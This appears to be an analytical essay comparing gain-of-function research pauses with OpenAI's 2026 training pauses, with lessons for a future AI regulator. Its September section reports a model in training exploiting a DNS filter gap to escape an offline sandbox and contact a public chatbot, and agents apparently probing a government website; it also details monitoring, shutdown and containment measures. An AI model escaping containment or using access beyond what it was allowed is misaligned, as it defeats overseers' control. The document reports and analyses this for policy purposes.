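### The line moves again

Officials have since redrawn the category twice.

| Text | What it covers | How certain the danger must be |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Flu, SARS and MERS viruses made more harmful or transmissible in mammals | "Reasonably anticipated", undefined |
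| 2017 HHS framework | Any pathogen enhanced so that it is likely to spread widely in humans and be highly virulent | "Reasonably anticipated", undefined |
| 2024 White House policy | Similar, but moderate disease can be enough; adds work that defeats existing immunity | "Reasonably anticipated", defined |
| 2025 executive order | Any infectious agent or toxin, if the work could have significant consequences for society and has one of seven listed outcomes | Covers work that seeks or achieves the outcome |

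The White House policy of May 2024 finally defined "reasonably anticipated". An outcome meets the definition if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", even without high confidence. An outcome they consider possible but highly unlikely does not qualify. The definition sets no numerical threshold, but it would not allow an official to wait for a likelihood of 50%.

The policy took effect on 6 May 2025, one day after President Trump ordered officials to replace it. His order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries of concern, and suspended it elsewhere at least until a new policy was ready. Officials had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the deadline. Meanwhile, NIH asked grant holders to identify which of their own projects the order covered. The new pause began seven and a half years after the government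 lifted the earlier one, and its definition of the research covered was wider and less settled.

The word "achieves" matters most for AI. It extends the rule to experiments whose dangerous results nobody predicted, which would have simplified the argument about the Wuhan mice. But the researcher doesn't learn that the rule applies until after making the virus. Limits based on test scores have the same weakness.

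### OpenAI's pause of August 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes separate safeguards for research, use inside the company and release to customers. Most are recent, and OpenAI developed many of them during or after two pauses.

The first pause followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers if they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and let some resume before others. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models "intended for deployment", and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

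OpenAI's two-week pause was much narrower than a stop on training. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and work on customer products. On a literal reading, the pause didn't cover a model that OpenAI was training purely for research.

The second reason for the pause was a model called Astra. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. By 1 September, further tests had confirmed that Astra met the threshold, and the company released it two days later with stronger safeguards. This is how the framework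 is supposed to work. At the Critical level it requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a pause lasts only until the company considers them adequate.

Under the same document, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Another company could easily have decided differently. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic, facing similar questions that month, concluded that it needed no pause on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report.

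Before resuming, OpenAI put stronger barriers around programs that run model-written code and greatly expanded its monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computation it covers. It made this monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning and tests with tools on any model "of Sol capability or higher" (Sol is another OpenAI model). This is a relative threshold, much like "more powerful than GPT-4", but it works better inside a company because OpenAI has both models, can run any test on them, and doesn't have to persuade a competitor that the comparison is fair.

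### Eleven days in September

The new safeguards soon failed. On 20 September, a model in training was answering research questions with an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filter for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and used the gap to contact a public chatbot. The monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Under the August rules, staff were expected to pause a run if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, staff stopped the run about two hours late.

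OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes two conditions for resuming. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and attack the system again itself to look for other gaps. These conditions are unusually clear, and they match what the pause covered. The pause stopped models from working in an environment that might leak, and the conditions required OpenAI to test that environment.

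The pause was wider than August's in that it was no longer limited to models intended for deployment. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers still kept running, as *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 noted. "Our most capable models" has no number attached, so an outsider couldn't tell whether it included the second-best model of the previous spring.

OpenAI resumed work on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the pause at 11 days, but most of the covered work may have stopped for less time, because OpenAI decided on the wider pause only after stopping the affected run, and announced it on 25 September. OpenAI did not resume training the model that had escaped. It planned to replace that model with a new run and more alignment training, although the old run had already penalised this kind of escape.

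KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company tightened its security controls and barred internet access for the training of frontier models. The run that escaped was already supposed to be offline, so for runs like it the change was in enforcement. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that by November a run would stop automatically if monitors detected that its model had reached the internet, and that a central system could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If this works in an emergency, it is a great improvement on two and a half hours.

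OpenAI was also still deciding what evidence to require. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published during the pause, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The paper treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as a goal to work towards. The September pause ended when OpenAI had repaired a particular fault, well before it had finished a general standard for evidence.

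Outsiders could check very little of this. They could read the company's account of the escape and see that its public services were still running, but nobody without access to its data centres could confirm that training had stopped. The public learned that training had resumed from an announcement on 23 October, three weeks later, carried by Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) and other outlets. By then, it was too late for anyone who thought OpenAI had resumed too early to ask it to wait. Forlini had made a similar complaint in August, when OpenAI had not yet published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack and nobody outside could judge whether the new protections were adequate.

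Outsiders can sometimes detect an escape through the systems that the agents target. The AI evaluator Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried to break into an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when Condon (2026) wrote *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Such evidence shows only what went wrong, and only if the target keeps good records. For anything else, the public depends on OpenAI to disclose incidents voluntarily under *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

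### The two cases on four points

| | Gain-of-function pause | OpenAI's pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted or measured? | The predicted result of an experiment | Test results for Astra; an actual escape in September |
| Who classified borderline work? | Funding agencies, after hearing from the researchers | OpenAI's own staff |
| Did the category change at lifting? | Yes, and twice more later | The safeguards changed; "most capable models" stayed loose |
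| Who could dispute the result? | Congress, auditors and the press, usually years later | Outsiders could criticise, but had no formal way to object |

OpenAI could decide faster because it had measurements. After a model had reached the internet, nobody needed to argue about whether one might. But if the first serious escape could be irreversible, as some people fear, a pause would have to begin before it happened. NIH had to act on forecasts for this reason, since nobody should make a pandemic virus to find out whether the rule applies. Astra is a middle case. OpenAI could test the model during development, but it tightened its safeguards before the tests were conclusive. A pause on superintelligence would also have to begin before there was conclusive evidence.

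In both cases, people with a stake in the work had a large part in classifying it. NIH dealt with researchers outside the agency, and an inspector general could read their correspondence seven years later. OpenAI did the work, classified it and kept the records itself. A future AI regulator could combine OpenAI's speed with NIH's written record by deciding within days and publishing its reasons with the decision, so that critics don't need an audit to find them.

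The change of category in 2017 is the more serious warning, because a regulator could release AI projects from a pause in the same way, by narrowing the definition of superintelligence. The old definition would still matter in disputes about who broke the rules. To avoid a repeat of the Wuhan argument, the law could require the regulator to list every project whose category changes under a new definition and to judge past conduct by the definition in force at the time.

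### Limits of the comparison

The gain-of-function pause worked by withholding government funding, so a scientist with private or foreign money could continue. An AI pause can't work this way, because companies pay for their largest training runs themselves. It would need legal powers, inspections and penalties, none of which NIH needed to halt 21 projects. Officials could also examine so few projects individually, whereas one AI company may start far more training runs than that in a week.

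OpenAI chose to pause its own work, so it didn't need a definition that rivals would accept, proof that others had stopped, or permission to start again. It could also keep each pause short and continue selling its products, which made the cost bearable. A ban lasting decades would differ in all of these respects.

The conditions for lifting the pauses were also easier to meet. OpenAI had to find and close a hole in a network, and an engineer can test whether it is closed. There is no equivalent test for the 2025 statement's condition, that scientists agree superintelligence will be safe and controllable.

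Even a modest pause by several companies would raise problems that OpenAI didn't face when it paused alone. TechSpot reports that Altman's support for Amodei's call to slow down had already helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The companies also couldn't count on the American government to coordinate them. In the week OpenAI announced its second pause, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.
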